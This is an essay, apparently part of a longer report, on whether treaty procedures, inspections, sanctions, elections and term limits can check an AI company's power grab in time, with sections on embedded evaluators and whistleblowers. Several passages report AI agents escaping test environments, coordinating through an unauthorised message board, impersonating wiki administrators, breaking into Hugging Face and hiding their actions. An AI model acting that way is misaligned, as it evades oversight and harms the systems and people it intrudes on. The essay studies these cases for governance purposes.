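In August 2022, Russia blocked the final text of a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in New York. The text mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian soldiers had seized that March. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia was the only country to block it. Because the conference worked by consensus, that one objection meant four weeks of negotiation ended without an agreed text.

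### Eleven reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. Most promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check that they comply. Five (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) may keep theirs but promise to pursue disarmament. Every five years the members hold a *review conference* to examine how well they are keeping these promises.

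Diplomats usually prepare at a two-week meeting in each of the three years before the conference. They then spend four weeks making speeches, arguing in committees and negotiating an outcome document, in which they agree how to interpret the treaty and recommend what members should do next. The 2010 document listed 64 recommended actions.

Bovens defines accountability as explanation, questioning and consequences. A review conference provides explanation and limited questioning but no consequences, because it can't fine, suspend or expel anyone. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes a draft of the 2026 document that would have had the nuclear powers discuss their national reports face to face at the next conference. Members were still trying to get such a discussion 56 years after the treaty took effect.

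The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, held from 27 April to 22 May, ended without an agreed document. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight to find a text everyone could accept. Much of the argument was about one sentence, that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Iran also objected that Viet had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet decided there was no consensus and never put the document forward. When the conference tried to save at least the part about improving future reviews, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House.

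The drafts had been getting weaker anyway. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was dropped from them, including a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

The 2015 review failed because the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East, and the 2026 failure was the third in a row. Members last agreed on an outcome in 2010 and will next meet for a review in 2031, so at least 21 years will separate agreed outcomes instead of the scheduled five. This cuts the chance that a random twelve-month period includes a productive review from 20% to under 5%. The record since 1975 is a bit better, with substantive decisions at five of the eleven reviews through 2026, or about one every ten years.

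A failed review doesn't suspend the treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said after the conference that the legal obligations remain, and the inspectors kept their role. Chatham House notes that far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than analysts feared in the 1960s. It argues that members should stop expecting a conference that needs every member's consent to judge a war that some of them are fighting. At the 1985 conference, the United States and the Soviet Union set aside their disputes to reach agreement.

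### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is reviewed about every five years and has no inspectors. Soviet scientists breached it by running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992, after three review conferences had met. At the first, in 1980, American diplomats asked about a suspicious anthrax outbreak the year before in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union blamed bad meat, and the conference adopted its final declaration.

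Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention failed to agree on a final document at their last two five-yearly reviews, in 2018 and 2023. This matters less than it might because they also meet every year, a council of 41 members meets several times a year, and both bodies can decide by vote. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights for using chemical weapons, and no single ally of Syria could block the decision. The vote still came four years after the attacks, mostly because investigators did not establish who had carried them out until 2020.

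### Inspections at short notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a much faster procedure. If a member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in that country, public or private, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons need only give the country 12 hours' notice before its inspectors land. The council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours.

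Once the inspectors have landed, the accused country can dispute the site's boundary and cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. They then normally have 84 hours inside and must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home. An accuser could know roughly what they found about two weeks after the start of the process.

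No government has ever demanded such an inspection. One that did would probably have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect the accused country to demand an inspection in return. Some governments may also have obeyed the convention because the procedure exists, but we can't know how many from the lack of inspections.

Inspectors have worked quickly when governments agreed to send them. On 21 August 2013, when Syria had not yet joined the convention, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. On 14 September it agreed with Russia on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and the council approved the plan on 27 September. Inspectors arrived in Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the attack, and by the end of the month Syria had destroyed the production equipment it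 had declared. But it had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in 2017.

Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request a *special inspection* when it doubts a country's account of its nuclear material. Romania invited one in 1992, after its dictatorship had fallen. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Seven weeks after the request, the agency reported the country to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider withdrawing but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal but left in 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, thirteen years after the IAEA's request.

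Inspectors regularly use another fast procedure. After they discovered in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drew up an additional agreement that more than 130 countries have since brought into force. It lets inspectors into a location with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. These visits are routine, so inspectors don't have to accuse anyone first, which probably explains much of the difference in use.

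### Sanctions that return by default

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual rule that kept a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any country in the deal could complain that Iran was seriously breaking it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but to stop the old ones from returning they needed nine votes and no vetoes.

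Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes. The sanctions returned on schedule on 28 September (27 September in New York).

The Europeans had taken far longer to decide to complain. Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits on enriched uranium since 2019, but the Europeans held back for six years in the hope of a settlement and acted seven weeks before the power expired. The United States had left the deal in 2018, so when it tried to use the power in August 2020, nearly all the other Council members ignored the attempt.

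The default rule got a penalty past a veto within a month, but it has so far done little to change what Iran does. Russia and China refuse to recognise the sanctions, and Iran broke off an arrangement it had just made with the inspectors. At the review conference eight months later, an American diplomat was still complaining that Iran denied the inspectors access.

### Rules that tighten without ratification

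Governments normally change a treaty by *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also allows *adjustments*, which can change the timetable for phasing out a chemical that the treaty already covers. Members try for consensus and can fall back on a two-thirds vote. An adjustment then binds every member, including any that opposed it, without further approval from national parliaments.

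The 1987 treaty required members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end that use completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They have made several more adjustments since, always by consensus.

This is fast for a treaty but slow compared with AI development. Someone must propose an adjustment at least six months before the annual meeting, and it normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of the decision. These two waiting periods alone normally take up a twelve-month window.

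Adjustments also apply only to chemicals already on the list. When members wanted to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced the banned gases and turned out to heat the climate, they needed an amendment. They adopted it in 2016, it came into force in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022. An AI treaty that limits the computing power used in training could have a similar clause for tightening the limit. But a tighter limit would not have covered models that improved by computing for longer when they answer, and members would have had to start an amendment.

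### What makes a procedure fast

Some regional organisations have fast procedures for responding to power grabs. In 1991 the Organization of American States adopted a rule that its foreign ministers must be able to meet within ten days if a member's democratic government is interrupted. When Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in April 1992, the ministers met eight days later and joined the pressure that led to new elections. The African Union suspended Burkina Faso a week after Damiba's coup in January 2022, but the suspension did not force him out.

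| Procedure | Time once someone starts it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection, chemical weapons | Inspectors inside within about 5 days | Never used |
| Special inspection, nuclear | No fixed deadline | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
| Short-notice nuclear access | 2 to 24 hours | Routine |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days | Worked in 2025; Iran has not complied |
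| Montreal Protocol adjustment | About a year or more | Used repeatedly since 1990 |
| Suspension after a coup, African Union | Days | Used often; the plotters often stay |

In every case, governments had agreed on the power beforehand, usually years before they needed it, so they did not have to negotiate over whether it existed. For inspections, an organisation also employed trained people who were ready to travel. The challenge inspection and the return of sanctions also go ahead unless enough members stop them. Delay usually helps the accused country, but it hurts them when action proceeds by default.

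Faster procedures help only if someone starts them. Governments have been quick to use procedures that require no accusation and very slow to use those that do. For AI, that is a reason to prefer a right to routine visits over a right to visits that require an accusation.

Treaties can shorten the notice lag even before they are in force. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, and the holdouts include the United States, China and Russia, as Kimball (2026) complains in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*. But the organisation preparing for the treaty has built a worldwide network of sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. AI has no equivalent network, because training runs don't produce seismic waves.

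### What exists for AI

The only binding international treaty devoted to AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. Its member governments adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

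The convention takes effect three to four months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union has ratified it but isn't a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from members. If all four came in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

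Even then the convention would do little to check an AI holder. Each country decides whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or to deal with them by "other appropriate measures". Norway and the European Union have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The European Union says it will meet its duties through its existing AI Act, so ratification has added little for companies there. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those exemptions cover the armies and intelligence services that matter most in a power grab.

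The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who write an annual report and shorter briefs in between. Their reports are "non-prescriptive" and exclude military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 UN members to discuss cooperation and share good practice. Its mandate also excludes military AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and its two chairs wrote a summary. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

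The panel has shown that an international body can react between its scheduled dates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel published an assessment two to three months later, on 21 September, which the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises. The panel found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing, and that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. The panel did not need the UN's approval to publish the assessment, but it could not order anyone to act on it.

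Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, also leads the International AI Safety Report, and some of the same scientists work on it. The report began as a yearly publication, but the first interim update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) came out in October 2025 because, Bengio wrote, the field was moving too quickly for "a single yearly publication to keep pace". A second update followed in November and the next full edition in February 2026. The report contains no policy recommendations.

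Leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI at the UN in September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable models. Of the bodies discussed here, only the Council could bind every government at once, and it can act very quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it ordered all countries to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. But the United States and China each have a veto. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the AI meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward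 global governance".

Yet on 25 September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both governments said they planned to hold the next talks in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union got their hotline working 71 days after signing the agreement. On 17 November, 53 days after the AI announcement, the United States and China still hadn't said publicly who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

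| Body or agreement | Timetable | Can it bind an AI holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Members will meet once it is in force | Not yet, and later only through national law |
| UN scientific panel | Yearly report, plus briefs | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | July 2026, then May 2027 | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with interim updates | No |
| UN Security Council | Can meet any day | Yes, through governments, unless one of five countries vetoes |
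| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks due November 2026; channel still being set up | No |

### Must an AI treaty be slow?

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubted that even superintelligent AI would speed up negotiations much. The Council of Europe's convention is a good example of the delay that worries them, since its negotiators started work in 2022 and it still isn't in force.

But governments have sometimes been far quicker. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Governments then negotiated a convention obliging countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. They opened it for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. The duty was light, everyone understood the danger, and the convention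 needed only three ratifications to take effect. Nearly five months after the Hugging Face breach, governments have agreed on one channel between two countries for AI incidents, but not on a general duty to report them.

Stricter treaties take longer, mostly because of the bargaining. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range missiles in December 1987, after six years of on-and-off talks. Within seven months, each side had recruited and trained inspectors and sent them to the other's bases. A country that wanted AI inspectors would not need decades to find them.

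If such a treaty existed and copied the procedures above, it could act within even a four-month window. A challenge inspection would produce preliminary findings after two weeks, and sanctions could return after 30 days. A Montreal-style adjustment would take too long, and a five-yearly review would help only if it happened to fall within the window. Even the faster procedures would work only if someone suspected the right laboratory early enough and the inspectors could tell what they were looking at.

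Surprise inspections would be harder to use for AI than for chemical weapons. Chemical weapons inspectors take samples, and within 12 hours of their arrival the accused country must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. A company could copy a model's weights out through a cable, or delete them, well before then. Data centres are harder to hide, so inspectors would probably learn more from checking a company's chip use every week than from one surprise visit.

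North Korea was poor and isolated, and it still refused an inspection and continued its nuclear program. The most likely holders of powerful AI are American and Chinese, and no group of other countries could force either government to open a laboratory. The arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow are therefore more useful precedents, because each side could punish the other by ending its own restraint. But those agreements also depended on neither side being far ahead. If one country were secretly making a jump in capability, it would have the least incentive to admit the other's inspectors during the months when they were needed.

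## Whether a later penalty restrains a holder now

Elections, shareholder votes and markets can restrain people through fear of a later penalty, just as fear of a challenge inspection may have kept some governments from making chemical weapons. A chief executive who expects a hostile vote in May may behave better in January, in which case the delay hardly matters. Premise 4 of the argument against these channels is that fear of a later penalty does not restrain an AI holder.

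Officials guess how a parliament or the voters would react to a plan, and drop the plans that would go down badly. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions in *Man and His Government* (1963). This influence is hard to see. If a president never sends Congress a bill because he expects Congress to reject it, a count of rejected bills will not show that Congress restrained him.

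The effect of a later penalty is also hard to measure, because a holder who behaves well may fear the penalty or may never have wanted to misbehave. To tell the difference, researchers need people who stop facing the penalty while little else about their position changes.

### Why a politician holds back

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, turned the idea into a calculation. His politician gains by spending more public money than voters want, because contractors return some of the excess as campaign contributions, future jobs or lecture fees. Voters set a limit and re-elect only a politician who stays within it. The politician stays within it if

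$$M - m < e^{-r\tau}(M + s - w)$$

Here $M$ is the most the politician could take in a year, $m$ is what he can still take within the voters' limit, $s$ is his salary and $w$ is what he would earn in another job. The left side is what he gives up now by holding back. The right side is what he would lose in the next term if voters threw him out, discounted at a yearly rate $r$ because that loss is one term, or $\tau$ years, away.

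Suppose a politician could take $100,000 a year while in office, would earn the same salary in any other job, and discounts the future at 5% a year. With four-year terms, voters can hold him to about $18,000 a year. If they try to hold him below that, he takes the full $100,000 and accepts defeat. With two-year terms, they can hold him to about $10,000. Barro concludes that if elections cost nothing, voters should review politicians continuously.

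Barro's voters can see exactly what the politician has spent, but the voters in Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) see only how well off they are at the end of a term, which depends partly on the politician's effort and partly on luck. They re-elect him if the results reach a certain level. He learns how lucky the term will be before he decides how hard to work. In a fairly good term, he does just enough to reach that level. In a bad one, reaching it would take more effort than the office is worth to him, so he stops trying and enjoys the job until his term ends.

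Voters can easily set the bar for re-election too high, so that the politician gives up too often, or too low, so that he makes little effort. In Ferejohn's simplest example, the politician gives up half the time even when voters choose the best bar. Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in Ferejohn's solution, which kept the bar constant. Voters do better if they start with a high bar and lower it over time, which gets more effort from the politician early on.

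In Ferejohn's model, politicians work harder to keep a more valuable office, and less hard if they expect to return soon after losing it. He therefore finds that voters have less control when two parties take turns in power. Similarly, a chief executive who remembers how quickly Sam Altman returned to OpenAI after its board fired him has less reason to fear removal.

Voters can also lose control of a politician by voting selfishly. If each voter considers only what they personally received, the politician needs to satisfy just over half of them. Those left out will accept less in return for their votes, the others have to match them, and eventually the politician doesn't have to give anyone anything. Voters regain control if they all judge the politician on a shared measure, such as the state of the economy. An AI company could similarly divide its critics by giving some of them cheap services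 or well-paid contracts.

### The chance that the channel still works

Barro assumes that the politician has no control over when elections take place or who runs them. A power grab is an attempt to gain that control, so the calculation needs one more quantity.

Let $G$ be what the holder would gain from the grab, and $P$ the penalty a channel would impose if it still worked when its turn came. Let $q$ be the probability, in the holder's own estimate, that it will still work. The holder refrains if

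$$G < qP$$

Suppose the holder values the gain at 50 and the loss from the penalty at 100. If it is sure that the next election will be free and fair, the expected penalty is 100, and it refrains. If it puts the chance of a free and fair election, $q$, at 70%, the expected penalty is 70, and it still refrains. Once $q$ falls below one half, the expected penalty is smaller than the gain and no longer restrains it.

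The delay itself has a modest effect. At Barro's discount rate of 5% a year, a penalty of 100 feels like 95 if it is a year away and 82 if it is four years away. The holder then stops holding back when $q$ falls below 0.53 for the yearly channel and 0.61 for the four-yearly one. If the holder comes to think its chance of escaping judgement is 90% rather than 10%, $q$ falls by 0.8, which is ten times the gap between those two thresholds.

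A long cycle weakens restraint more if the holder expects its chance of escape to grow over time. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance each year of getting beyond the channels' reach. Then $q$ is 0.8 for a judgement one year away and 0.41 for one four years away. In the example, an annual vote would restrain this holder and a four-yearly election would not.

The condition assumes the holder keeps the gain even if it is punished later. That fits an executive who breaks a safety rule to beat a rival to market, but plotters gain nothing from a failed coup. If the holder gets the gain only when the channel fails, it refrains as long as $(1-q)G$ is less than $qP$. In the example, the penalty then restrains the holder until $q$ falls to one third. However, lasting control of a country could be worth far more to a plotter than any penalty could take away. With a gain of 1,000 and a penalty of 100,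 $q$ would have to stay above 0.91 to restrain the plotter.

Some political scientists doubt that voters reward or punish conduct at all. LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior* quotes Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, who call election outcomes "essentially random choices among the available parties". A penalty deters misconduct only if misconduct makes the penalty more likely. If removal from office is a penalty of 100, and voters would remove a leader 50% of the time after misconduct and 40% of the time after good conduct, misconduct raises the expected penalty by only 10.

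### Governors who could not run again

A politician in a final term has no re-election to lose, and in Barro's model takes as much as possible. Ferejohn explains how this problem could spread to earlier terms. If voters expect misconduct in the last term, they will refuse to elect anyone to it. The previous term then becomes the last, so the politician misbehaves in that one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that parties last forever and discipline their members.

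American governors provide a test, because some states bar them from running again after one or two terms. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not, but only when the governor was a Democrat. The effect faded when the same economists added data up to the mid-1990s.

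*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) suggests that changes in term limits hid the harm done when governors have no re-election to seek. In the 1950s, most governors who could not run again were in their only term. Later, many states allowed two terms, so the governors who could not run again had already won re-election. Voters had removed some of the worse ones, and those who remained had more experience.

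To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues used 14 states that moved from a one-term to a two-term limit between 1950 and 2000. They compared first-term governors who could not run again with all other governors, controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide year-to-year changes and each state's own trend.

| Outcome | First-term governors who could run again | Second-term governors who could not |
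|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | about 5% lower | about 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | about 4% lower | about 3% lower |
| State's borrowing cost | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Economic growth | 0.7 points a year higher | 0.45 points higher, possibly by chance |

The middle column shows the effect of facing another election, since both groups of governors were in their first term. The growth figure is large, about a quarter of these states' average growth. Some states may have changed the law because they liked the governor they had, but the results held when Alt and colleagues left out the governors in office when the law changed. A separate comparison of states with two-term limits and states with none gave less clear results. Second-term governors who could not run again had higher borrowing costs and probably higher taxes, but spending and growth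 did not differ reliably.

Fowler (2024) points out in *Term Limits* that lower taxes and spending are not necessarily better, so borrowing costs and growth are more useful measures. Fowler also describes research that compared the same state legislators before and after they became unable to run again, and found that they sponsored fewer bills and missed more votes afterwards. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found in *Distributive Politics and Electoral Incentives* that such legislators also brought less state money to their own districts, which may be good for everyone else in the state. The finding closest to abuse of power comes from Brazil. Alt and colleagues report that mayors there who could run for re-election were less corrupt on average than those who could not.

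These studies are strong evidence that expecting to be judged later has some effect on people in power, but much weaker evidence of how people behave when the prize is enormous. A governor who can't run again gains a quieter life or some freedom over the budget, and has no realistic chance of ruling the state for good. State courts and legislatures still work, and many governors hope to become senators or presidents. The studies therefore measure the effect of removing one penalty while most others remain, whereas an AI holder past the point of no return would face none of these penalties.

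Unlike American governors, some leaders can change their own term limits, and they sometimes try to when they reach a final term. Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years when, in October 2014, he asked parliament to lift the limit that would have ended his presidency the following year. Protesters set fire to the parliament building on the day of the vote, and he resigned the next day.

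### Two AI companies

Suppose an AI company's best model is a few months ahead of everyone else's. Its chief executive could use the model to gain illegitimate influence over the government, but thinks there is a 70% chance that rivals will catch up and a court will eventually hear the case. If the gain is 50 and the penalty is 100, the expected penalty of 70 exceeds the gain, so the chief executive refrains.

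A second company has the same lead, shareholders and legal obligations, but its AI systems are improving themselves. Its chief executive is 98% sure that nobody will ever catch up, so the expected penalty is 2. Elections and annual meetings are still scheduled, but they restrain this chief executive about as much as the next election restrains a governor who is retiring.

Premise 4 is therefore false for the first company and close to true for the second. The chief executive's confidence doesn't have to be justified for a later penalty to fail as a restraint. A plotter who is wrongly sure of success will still try, and may do a lot of damage before a court intervenes.

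A company could also turn from the first kind into the second within months, and outsiders might not notice if it kept its best model in-house. Its record until then would be reassuring because it had good reason to behave, so a regulator who relaxed the rules after five clean years could be doing so just as that reason disappeared. Voters in Ferejohn's account protect themselves by refusing to grant a last term. The equivalent for AI would be to set limits while every company is still unsure of winning and might accept them.

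### What might still restrain a confident holder

Prosecution can reach a leader who will never face another election, as it reached Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea. He must have known that it could, since as a prosecutor he had helped to convict an earlier president, Park Geun-hye, but he still declared martial law in 2024. He may also have expected a short stay in prison. South Korean courts convicted two former generals turned presidents in 1996 over the coup that brought them to power, and both were pardoned and freed by the end of 1997. Park was pardoned too, after less than five years in prison.

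In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for some official acts and presumptive immunity for the rest. Company executives have no such protection, although a friendly president could pardon them for federal crimes. Liability can also backfire, because a leader who could be imprisoned after leaving office may escalate from a small abuse to an attempt to stay in power permanently.

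Barro suggests rewards instead, such as a pension that politicians lose if they misbehave in their last term, or a job their party gives them afterwards. He notes that the reward must leave politicians at least as well off as if they had taken everything they could. Taxpayers could perhaps afford that for an official who pads contracts, but no pension could match permanent control of a country.

Rivals who might catch up before the point of no return restrain a holder by keeping $q$ high. But they also give it a reason to hurry. Suppose the chief executive is convinced that a rival will seize power if nobody else does, and that the chief executive would then lose 30. Moving first gains 50 and avoids that loss, so $q$ has to stay above 0.8 instead of 0.5 to deter the move. Two companies that distrust each other could both reason this way.

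Concern for its legacy might restrain a holder that no longer worries about elections, since a legacy matters even in a last term. In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole (2004) model officials who want to leave a legacy as well as stay in office. Yet an official who believes that later generations will thank them may feel free to ignore the public now. The legacy in the model can also consist of favours to an interest group, which may be generous in return. And a holder that controlled the AI systems through which people learn history would have considerable influence over its own legacy.

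Some leaders would behave well without any threat. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) allow for this in their study of elected officials by assuming that some politicians are never tempted to slack. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a weaker re-election incentive can help voters, because politicians then act on their real preferences and voters can see whom to remove. That works for a first-term governor, whom voters can still replace. It would be a terrible way to learn the real preferences of the head of a dominant AI company, who may no longer be replaceable by then.

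Leaders who doubt their own future conduct can arrange for others to restrain them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is some evidence that the company's founders wanted such a check, but the founders may be able to overrule it with the employees' help. A founder who sincerely wants a limit has to make it irrevocable while the company could still lose, because a founder sure of winning could undo anything weaker.

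## Making the channels faster or AI slower

When a company breaks a limit it once accepted, somebody has to notice and stop it while there is still time. Most proposals to help would shorten one part of the response time, and the rest would slow AI development to allow more time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is too late because companies use new models themselves long before releasing them, so the worst failures may happen in-house. Outside testers also can't see much of what matters, such as whether the company monitors every place where it runs a model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that checking the finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging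 Face, because the problem began much earlier in development.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company admit embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company computers and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). However, Anthropic can make METR remove certain sensitive findings.

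Having outside evaluators work inside AI companies could shorten the notice lag a lot. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date those doubts applied to, but it published its assessment of the acceleration one week after its staff finished their work at the company. The staff had been there for eleven weeks and had probably seen signs of the acceleration much earlier. Evaluators who find something urgent need permission to raise the alarm before they finish their report.

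OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning (training by reward) run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

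Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was saying by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models could act against users.

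The main objection is that the evaluators depend on the company they are supposed to check. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it for money, but it admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled how to fund them or what they should be allowed to see. Accenture is a particularly odd choice of evaluator because it is a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

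Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR can warn people who have that power, and if Anthropic threw the evaluators out, that would also be a warning.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what evaluators never see. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to solve tasks together. On 26 May, some of the agents began posing as one of the site's administrators. The public found out in early September, although OpenAI had apparently known for many months.

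California's SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, and requires the companies to set up an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a hidden loyalty in a model might not qualify. Companies worry that wider protection would let staff leak trade secrets, which is a good reason to send reports to officials and not to the press. A bigger problem is that a company that automates its research will have fewer people who could notice a danger and report it.

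Earlier warning of a problem does little for channels with fixed dates. A US presidential election has a 14% chance of coming in time within a twelve-month window if voters need three months to learn of a problem and campaign on it. If evaluators and whistleblowers cut those three months to one, the chance rises only to 18%. People who can act on any day gain the most from earlier warning.

### Powers granted in advance

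On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight over Oregon. The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 planes of that type. Congress had given the agency this power decades earlier, so lawmakers did not need to vote. A regulator with similar authority over AI could halt a training run within days of a warning, well within a four-month window.

But the same agency took three days to ground the 737 MAX 8 after one crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the second such crash in five months. China and the European Union grounded it sooner. The agency had let Boeing do much of the certification work, and an AI regulator would rely on the companies for information in the same way.

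The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating such a regulator. From August 2026, it lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the developer if it refuses. But these powers mostly cover models that a company puts on the market, so they offer little protection against models it keeps for its own research.

### From lawsuit to order in 17 days

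Courts can already act between scheduled dates, and a 2026 dispute shows how quickly. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors not to do business with it.

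| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Anthropic sued |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California | 0 |
| 24 March | Judge Rita Lin holds a hearing | 15 |
| 26 March | Lin blocks the ban temporarily | 17 |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the ban was illegal retaliation | 171 |
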